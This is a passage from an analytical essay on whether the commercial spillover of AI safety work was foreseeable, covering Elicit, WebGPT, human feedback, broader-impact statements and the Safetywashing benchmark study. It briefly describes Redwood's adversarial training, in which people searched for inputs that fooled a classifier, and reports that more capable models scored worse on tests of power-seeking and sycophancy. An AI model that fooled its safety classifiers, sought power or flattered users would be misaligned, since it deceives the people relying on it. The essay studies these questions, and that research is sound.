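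In early 2022 Elicit had about 1,500 monthly users, and at least 8% of them had ties to effective altruism or the rationalist community, where much of the concern about AI risk began. When Elicit became a company, it had over 200,000. It listed Harvard, Genentech, Novartis and OpenAI among its users' workplaces. One of its sample questions was a request for every dataset used to study logical reasoning, which is something an AI researcher would ask for. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was among the investors. This shows that people in AI knew about Elicit and that some used it, but not that it sped up their work.

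By the time of its second funding round, Elicit had more than 400,000 monthly users. If 8% still came from those communities, that would be 32,000 people, probably more than the communities contain, so the people Ought promised to favour must have become a smaller share of Elicit's users. The published evaluations come mostly from medicine, which suggests that health researchers are an important group of users, but they are also the most likely to publish an evaluation of a review tool.

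AI developers can now get tools built for them. Semafor's *Autonomous labs seek to solve information ‘overload’* (2026) describes Autoscience, a start-up whose agents read published papers and run experiments to improve companies' AI models. Autoscience's chief executive said that AI can search 17,000 papers for those relevant to a modelling problem. Ought's questioner feared this use in 2022. The availability of such tools also weakens the case against Elicit, because a company that wants literature search for AI development doesn't need a tool designed around medical trials.

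### Better judgment before more powerful AI

Ought originally argued for differential progress, which means speeding up protective technology relative to dangerous technology. Elicit still makes a version of this argument. When it announced its second funding round, it said that AI could reshape the world economy as early as 2027, and that institutions lacked the tools to gather evidence and make high-stakes decisions during the transition.

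In 2025 Cotton-Barratt and Lizka Vaintrob made a more general case at Forethought, a research organisation, for speeding up certain AI applications. They accepted that general AI progress would eventually bring most useful applications, but thought people could influence which ones came first. Even a small speed-up could matter, they argued, if it meant that a tool for reducing a risk arrived before the capability that creates that risk. They included tools for forecasting and judgment among the applications worth speeding up.

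The same tool often helps both sides. Anyone who pays can use a public research assistant, unlike a laboratory's internal tool. Restricting access would reduce this problem, but it conflicts with selling the product widely.

Better reasoning also may not lead to better decisions. The reader who questioned Ought in 2022 was uneasy about assuming that people who plan better will be more careful about catastrophic risks. Governments had neglected pandemics, for example, even though experts could predict them reasonably well. Ought had replied that careless people would notice more unintended consequences if good reasoning took little effort. That may be true of people who want to know about the consequences, but lack of knowledge wasn't the main problem in the pandemic case. Ought suggested a randomised trial of whether Elicit improves people's reasoning, which could have helped settle this,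 but no such trial seems to have appeared.

A research assistant can make biased reasoning easier by helping users quickly find studies that support what they already believe. Ought's answer was to show critical papers and to avoid favouring studies simply because many others cited them. It conceded that Elicit might give people who wanted one-sided evidence a slight advantage in the short term, but it expected other search tools to be just as useful to them soon.

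That reply also limits how much benefit can be credited to Elicit. OpenAI released deep research in early 2025, about three years after Elicit had a working literature review. Three years would have been a substantial head start in improving judgment if many policymakers had used Elicit, but in 2022 it had a few thousand regular users and still misrepresented many of the abstracts it summarised. Forethought's argument is stronger for tools that general developers have little reason to build, such as those for checking an AI's claims about its own safety, than for a literature assistant with obvious commercial value.

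### Which way the influence ran

General AI seems to have influenced Elicit more than the reverse. In an essay for the OECD, Byun and Stuhlmüller describe building Elicit on the language models that followed GPT-3's release in 2020. Ought expected those models to keep improving without its help, and concentrated on the data and instructions needed to use them well. It acknowledged that using larger models might be the best way to solve some product problems.

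Elicit probably contributed much less in return. Other developers may have learned something from Ought, which published its software for dividing tasks into steps and was among the first to fine-tune GPT-3. Ought's writing on process supervision had some influence at DeepMind, but through the research argument rather than through Elicit. No public evidence suggests that Elicit led OpenAI to release deep research sooner.

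This looks mainly like general AI overtaking a specialised tool, roughly as Ought had feared. In a comment on *My notes for managees at Ought*, Stuhlmüller called Elicit a bet on dividing tasks into understandable parts. He thought this might be a safer way to train powerful AI if it could scale as well as end-to-end training. Deep research won much of the same market with a model that OpenAI had trained to carry out the whole browsing task.

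Specialised systems can still improve on general models. Polityka's *AI tworzy przeglądy specjalistycznej literatury lepiej niż naukowcy* (2026) reports on OpenScholar, a literature tool by American universities and the Allen Institute for AI that searches 45 million papers and checks its own drafts for missing evidence. A small version gave more accurate answers than GPT-4o. In blind comparisons with human-written answers, experts preferred GPT-4o's answers 32% of the time when it worked alone and 70% of the time when it worked inside OpenScholar. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the gap may be smaller today, but the result suggests that a careful procedure and a stronger model work best together.

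Elicit has ended up with much the same combination, which keeps only part of what Ought wanted. A reader can compare a summary with the sentence it cites, which is useful no matter who trained the model. But Ought also wanted to build powerful AI from small parts whose workings people understood. Quotations and screening columns let users check Elicit's work, but they don't change how other companies train the large models Elicit uses.

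## Which effects were foreseeable, and from what signals

An effect was foreseeable only if someone could have predicted it with useful confidence from the evidence available at the time. This standard is demanding, and people who judge these projects today know that ChatGPT, search chatbots and reasoning models followed, so they can easily read the earlier papers as warnings.

### Judging forecasts without hindsight

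In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. He told some of them that one of these had happened and didn't tell the others the outcome. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the account. People who thought they knew the result rated it as more likely than people who hadn't been told, even when the result Fischhoff gave them was false. They also found different facts in the account important. In follow-up experiments, people who knew the result overestimated how well they, or others, could have predicted it without that knowledge, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias.

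Nakano and colleagues had ordinary reasons for using Microsoft's Bing for WebGPT's searches. Search engines already worked well, and using one let the researchers concentrate on how the model used it to answer questions. The choice can seem like a clue only in hindsight, because Microsoft released a chatbot in Bing fourteen months later.

A fair test of foreseeability needs a cut-off date before the main outcome. For human feedback and WebGPT, a suitable date is 29 November 2022, the day before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A later date would make the test too easy for WebGPT, because after ChatGPT almost anyone could predict more chatbots. The cut-off for process supervision is the end of August 2024, just before o1-preview, and for Elicit it is the end of August 2023, just before Elicit became a company.

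Only evidence that outsiders could see by those dates should count. This excludes the chat version of WebGPT, which OpenAI had not announced, and the private arguments that Habryka recalled having in the two years before ChatGPT. His public comments about web browsing in August 2022 do count, as does Hilton's earlier concession that truthful models might attract more investment in scaling AI. OpenAI's staff knew more than the public, so some effects may have been foreseeable only to them.

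One person's correct prediction also isn't enough to show that an effect was foreseeable. If twenty people each name a different research project as the next one to transform the AI industry, and one of them is right, that person looks prescient even though the group did no better than chance. Habryka was right that more developers would build agents that browse the web, but he gave no probability or date, and nobody has compared that forecast with a full list of his others. His comment shows that a well-informed person could see the possibility, but not how confident such a person should have been.

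### Six signals in the four cases

Six features of a project might have warned of a commercial effect:

- People prefer its results to those of a much larger model or of other people, so the method could save money or replace paid work.
- The goal itself requires the system to be about as useful as its competitors.
- The developers are already moving the method into a product.
- The authors describe use by very large numbers of people.
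- Rival groups are close behind, which suggests that several organisations see a use for the work.
- The project shares staff or infrastructure with product work, so the method can reach a product easily.

| Signal | Human feedback | WebGPT | Process supervision | Elicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred to people or a larger model | Yes: summaries beat people's own 61% of the time | Yes: answers beat the demonstrators' 56% of the time | No: more accurate, but no test with users | No: many summaries were still wrong |
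| Goal demands usefulness | Yes: follow customers' instructions | Yes: truthful models had to be competitive | Partly: OpenAI welcomed better performance but didn't require it | Yes: researchers had to choose to use it |
| Moving into production | Yes: tested on requests from OpenAI's customers | No public sign | No public sign | Yes: already open to users |
| Authors describe mass use | Partly: warned of lost jobs, not of a mass product | Yes: a possible main way of learning about the world | No: discussed mathematics and alignment | Yes: wanted to scale up open-ended reasoning |
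| Rivals close behind | Partly: DeepMind, with a former OpenAI researcher | Yes: Facebook, Google and DeepMind | Yes: DeepMind published first | Partly: Ought expected other tools to catch up |
| Shared staff or infrastructure | Yes: the summarisation and InstructGPT teams overlapped | Yes: InstructGPT's first two authors worked on it | Yes: built on GPT-4 | Yes: one team did research and product |

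The evidence for human feedback was already substantial in 2020. Stiennon and colleagues reported that labelers preferred their larger model's summaries overall to those people had written, and gave full marks to 45% of the model's summaries, compared with 23% of the human-written ones. The model had learned only from Reddit posts but also summarized news articles nearly as well as the human-written reference summaries. That mattered commercially because a company would not have to collect new judgments for every task. OpenAI's team found its labelers through a freelancing site and two labeling companies, so a rival with enough money could have hired similar people.

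WebGPT also improved quickly on earlier work. People preferred its answers to Reddit's 69% of the time, compared with 23% for the best model from another group earlier in 2021. Part of the gain came from using far more computing power, but a company could buy that too. Nakano and colleagues opened their paper by suggesting that systems of this kind could become one of the main ways people learn about the world. A reader in December 2021 could have foreseen that such a system might become a product.

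Elicit's marks should count for less, because Ought built it as a product from the start, and noting that a product was moving into production is hardly a prediction. Process supervision has the weakest signals of the four, with a clear yes only for rivals and shared infrastructure. Its effect on later products is also the most speculative. There may have been little spillover, or there may have been real spillover that these signals missed.

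A large commercial effect looked likely by the spring of 2022, but someone deciding in 2017 whether to start work on human feedback could not have predicted it with any confidence from these signals. At that time, OpenAI and DeepMind had simulated robots and Atari games, no product, and an early language trial that didn't look promising. Most of the evidence in the table came three to five years later, when much of the work was complete. A forecast made in 2022 could still have influenced what OpenAI published and released, though other groups already had the papers.

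### Two projects without a comparable product effect

All four projects are disputed because of what followed them. A signal found in all four may also appear in safety projects that had no commercial results, in which case it has no predictive value. Two projects from the same period provide a small check on this.

Redwood Research trained a language model to continue stories without describing anyone being injured. According to *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, Redwood designed the project to test ways of making failures extremely rare, even when someone tries to provoke them. Redwood used a second model, a classifier, to reject continuations that described an injury. People then searched for passages that fooled the classifier, and Redwood trained it on what they found, a method called adversarial training. In 2022 Redwood reported that this roughly doubled the time people needed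 to find a new failure. The project led to no known product. Screening a model's output with a classifier became common, but the idea is fairly obvious and has other origins.

The other project, OpenAI's book summarisation, tested whether people could supervise a task too large for them to check directly. OpenAI reported in 2021 that the model's summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for about 5% of books.

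| Signal | Fiction without injury | Book summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred to people or a larger model | No: aimed to preserve quality, not raise it | No: usually worse than people's summaries |
| Goal demands usefulness | No: the goal was very rare failures | No: chosen to test dividing up a task |
| Moving into production | No | Partly: used human feedback, which was on its way into products |
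| Authors describe mass use | No | No: the books were a test case |
| Rivals close behind | Partly: many academics studied adversarial training | Partly: others were working on long documents |
| Shared staff or infrastructure | No: a separate non-profit | Yes: the OpenAI team behind the Reddit summaries |

The presence of rivals doesn't distinguish the two groups, because most useful research has somebody else working on something similar. Having several rivals pursue the same idea also affects the forecast in opposite ways, since it makes a product more likely to appear but reduces the project's effect on when it appears. Shared staff and infrastructure distinguish Redwood from the rest, but they don't distinguish the book project, which came from the same company and team as a project with a very large effect.

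A goal that demands usefulness is the best signal. It is fully present in three of the four disputed projects, partly present in the fourth, and absent from both comparison projects. It is also often visible at the start, when researchers can still choose a different project. User preference, mass use and a move into production are weaker signals because each is clearly present in only two of the disputed projects and so misses about half the cases. None is clearly present in either comparison project, although the book project partly counts as a move into production.

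Before any of these outcomes, Hilton had cited the injury-in-fiction and book-summary projects as examples of projects that test one particular method, in contrast to competitive systems like WebGPT. He thought such projects were less likely to be "pulled in unwanted directions". Their history fits his expectation. But he had picked these two projects to illustrate the contrast, so comparing them with WebGPT is almost bound to make a project's goal look important. Comparing six safety projects drawn at random from 2021 would be a much better test.

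Six cases are too few to prove much. Suppose a signal is unrelated to commercial effects and appears in four of the six projects. There are fifteen ways to choose four projects from six, so the signal has a one in fifteen chance of appearing in exactly the four disputed ones. With six such signals, if they are independent, the chance that at least one separates the groups perfectly is 1 − (14/15)⁶, or about one in three. Several of the marks are also close calls, and anyone who gives them today knows what followed. Even the book project's lack of commercial effect is debatable, because the InstructGPT team cited the project and it gave OpenAI more practice with human feedback.

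Even a good signal would raise many false alarms. If 10 of 100 safety projects were going to have a large effect on products, a signal that appeared in 80% of those 10 and 20% of the other 90 would flag 8 projects correctly and 18 wrongly. Fewer than a third of the flagged projects would have a large effect. A flag could justify discussing what to publish, but would hardly justify cancelling the project.

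### Whether, how much, when and by what route

By 2022, it was predictable that human feedback and WebGPT would have some spillover. Ought had also conceded that Elicit might contribute something to AI development, and OpenAI hoped that process supervision's negative alignment tax would attract other developers. In each case, someone involved in the work had publicly acknowledged that it might make AI more useful or speed up its development.

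Nobody could have forecast the size of the effect with much confidence. Even afterwards, Christiano and Habryka could not agree how much ChatGPT, or human feedback by itself, had sped up AI. Researchers therefore can't be blamed for failing to predict the size, but any who treated the effect as certain to be small can be, because the evidence didn't support that either.

The timing was only a little easier to foresee. Hilton expected that within a few years AI would be able to do a large share of the text-based tasks that need no special expertise and take a person up to about ten minutes. Readers could reasonably use that forecast to estimate when a general assistant might become possible, but not to predict that OpenAI would release a free one before the end of that year, or that the public would take it up so quickly.

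Most people were wrong about how these projects would have their effects. People argued about WebGPT's access to the web, but WebGPT most clearly influenced the conversational format of ChatGPT, which launched without web access. OpenAI hoped that others would adopt rewards for reasoning steps, but DeepSeek got strong reasoning mainly by rewarding final answers. Ought worried that Elicit might help AI developers, and general-purpose models eventually took over much of Elicit's market.

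These distinctions affect how a team can use a forecast. A team that expects some commercial effect can delay publication or choose a less commercially valuable version of the project. It needs at least a rough estimate of the effect's size to decide whether the safety benefit is worth the acceleration, and it needs to know how a particular harm would come about in order to prevent it. The evidence available before ChatGPT was often good enough for the first of these uses but not for the other two.

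### What authors foresaw in 2020

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its possible effects on society, good and bad. The requirement is the nearest thing to a large experiment in whether researchers can foresee the effects of their own work. It applied to the paper by Stiennon and colleagues on summarisation.

Most authors wrote very little. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers and found that they averaged 169 words. In about 10% of papers, authors effectively declined to write one, for example by putting "Not applicable". The share was 25% for theoretical papers, where this was allowed. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. Authors also tended to write more about benefits than harms, which is understandable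 because they had little to gain by drawing attention to possible objections to their paper.

In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) categorised the effects named in 300 of these statements. The most common themes included efficiency (30%), bias (24%) and privacy (19%). Only about 10% of the statements indicated when an effect might occur, and these were rarely more specific than immediate or long-term. Neither faster progress towards powerful AI nor more investment in it was a category. Statements like the one by Stiennon and colleagues, about malicious use and lost jobs, fit this pattern.

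Many authors foresaw effects close to those that critics of human feedback feared, but listed them as benefits. They wrote that their methods would make AI cheaper, more accurate or available to more people, which the critics would count as acceleration. Asking researchers to list harms therefore won't reveal a spillover that they regard as an achievement.

Other researchers argued that their work was unlikely to make misuse much easier because it only improved an existing method. This is the replaceability argument again, and it can be right. But a modest technical improvement can have a large effect if customers were waiting for it. InstructGPT was also an improvement to an existing model, and contractors preferred a small version of it to the far larger GPT-3.

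Nanayakkara and colleagues thought most authors had written their statements near the end of the research, partly because NeurIPS announced the requirement when much of the work was already under way. By then the authors could change how they described a project but not whether they did it. Neither team checked the statements against later events, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done so. The statements are therefore evidence of what authors were willing to write down, but not of how accurate their predictions were. Ashurst and colleagues also warned against judging the requirement by its first year, when authors had little guidance and few examples. NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist in 2021.

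### A checklist from before ChatGPT

More specific questions might get better answers. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed a sheet of questions for researchers to answer about their own safety papers. Half of the sheet concerns general capability. Researchers explain how their work improves safety more than capability, and how it might hasten general capability or catastrophic risk. They then tick whichever of four boxes apply: the work advances an ordinary AI task, it helps with certain general goals, the ability it studies correlates with general intelligence in people, or it improves safety by improving capability.

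Hendrycks and Mazeika's list of general goals includes following clear instructions, being helpful and informative, reasoning, doing research, and giving models access to the internet. InstructGPT would fall under the first two, process supervision under reasoning, Elicit under research, and WebGPT under internet access. In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released, they also wrote that both truthfulness and some kinds of training on user preferences could have "predictable capabilities externalities".

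The list is impressive, but less so than it looks, because InstructGPT and WebGPT were already public, and Hendrycks and Mazeika discussed recent work that used reinforcement learning to fit language models to users' preferences. Anyone who had read those papers could have written a list that covered them. The list did come before OpenAI's process supervision paper and before Elicit became a company.

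The checklist would probably have flagged the book project too, but not Redwood's, since summarisation is an ordinary AI task. That makes one false alarm in six cases. The rate among AI papers in general would be much higher, because the list of goals also includes efficiency, optimisation, classification and generating text, which together cover a large part of machine learning. With so many papers ticking the same box, a tick doesn't distinguish a method that leads to ChatGPT from one that saves a few minutes of computing.

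Authors also fill in the sheet themselves, and the worked examples show how much discretion this gives them. In one example, a project on moral behaviour in text games had also made some widely used software faster. Its authors left the box for general goals empty because other tools offered similar speed-ups and theirs made little difference. In another, on detecting unusual inputs, the authors acknowledged that the field could help models learn more efficiently but left the same box empty because this had rarely happened so far. Both decisions may well be right. But the builders of human feedback and WebGPT could also have left the box empty by arguing that someone else would do it or that it hadn't happened yet.

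The sheet is most useful for making researchers consider a possible side effect before they publish. It has no questions about how large that effect would be or when it would occur. Hendrycks and Mazeika say in the template that no single answer decides whether a project reduces risk. They also wanted researchers to measure the effects by testing whether a new method improves safety more than it improves general capability.

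### Measuring safety against general capability

Hendrycks later took part in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a large study of whether common safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. The title refers to presenting progress in capability as progress in safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They combined these into a single capability score for each model, using a standard method that finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. That score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they have no consistent relationship, and −100% means one is the reverse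 of the other. With five models, swapping two neighbours in one ranking would lower the correlation from 100% to 90%.

| Benchmark | What researchers used it to study | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with people's preferences | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Scalable oversight | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Alignment with people's preferences | 62.1% |
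| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking behaviour in games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's own opinion | −66.8% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. TruthfulQA, which WebGPT's developers used to test their model, therefore correlated more strongly with general capability than capability tests typically do with each other. Its correlation was still 69.7% among models without chat training, so chat training alone doesn't explain it. In the last two rows, higher scores mean safer behaviour, so the negative correlations mean that more capable models tended to behave worse. About half of all the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability.

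A developer can use these figures to predict which scores will rise as models improve. If TruthfulQA scores go up whenever a company trains a larger model, ordinary development will probably produce the gains a safety team is working toward. That supports both the builders' claim that their work was replaceable and the critics' claim that it was hard to distinguish from making AI better in general.

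The figures compare different models, and the more capable ones give more truthful answers. This can't show that truthfulness research speeds up AI by improving capability or sales. To measure that spillover, researchers would have to apply the safety method to a single model and see what else changes.

Even that test would have missed most of the commercial effect of human feedback. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored about the same as its predecessor on most conventional tests. It improved more clearly at writing, such as rhyming verse, and at tasks given without worked examples. A team that checked only the conventional scores in 2022 would have reported almost no side effect on capability, days before the public showed how much it valued an easier-to-use model.

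A benchmark's correlation with capability can also change over time. In 2021, Nakano and colleagues found that larger GPT-3 models did not give more answers on TruthfulQA that were both true and informative, but larger WebGPT models did. A researcher who had applied the later correlation method to GPT-3 alone might have concluded that TruthfulQA measured something separate from capability, and that work on it would have little spillover. Ren and colleagues suspected a similar change in some tests of whether models can withstand deliberately misleading inputs, which may once have measured something distinct but now mostly follow capability.

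"Safetywashing" (2024) concludes that verbal arguments are a poor guide to which benchmarks depend on capability, and that researchers need to measure the relationship. This is a little too strong. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika argued, without measuring it, that making a model more truthful could also make it more capable, since one way to do so is to make it more accurate. The later finding that TruthfulQA scores correlate strongly with general capability fits their argument. Hendrycks and Mazeika also worked on "Safetywashing", so the finding isn't independent confirmation, but it does suggest that a simple argument can sometimes point in the right direction.

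Whether calibration appears to improve with capability also depends heavily on how it is measured. If one model is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time, and another is 90% confident and right 90% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated. The second still gets a better Brier score, a common measure that adds to the calibration error a term that shrinks as answers become more reliably right. In this example the term is p(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy, so it is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy had a 95.5% correlation with the Brier score and a 20.1% correlation with calibration error alone. A company using the Brier score could therefore report better calibration just by training a more accurate model, even though calibration research may have little to do with capability.

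Safety work can still be valuable when its results correlate with capability. Reducing false medical answers protects patients whether the improvement comes from a better safety method or a larger model. Two models of similar capability can also differ in truthfulness. A correlation of 81.2% leaves about a third of the variation in the rankings unexplained (1 − 0.812² = 0.34), and research on truthfulness could account for some of that. Ren and colleagues argue only that researchers should prefer problems that will remain as models improve, and should not claim progress in safety unless they have improved it relative to capability. A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that safety research is good, because a meaningless benchmark could also have one.

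Waiting for more capable models to become more truthful means accepting more dangerous models too. The same study found that more capable models knew much more about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. A method that makes an existing model more truthful avoids this, although customers may value the result just as much.
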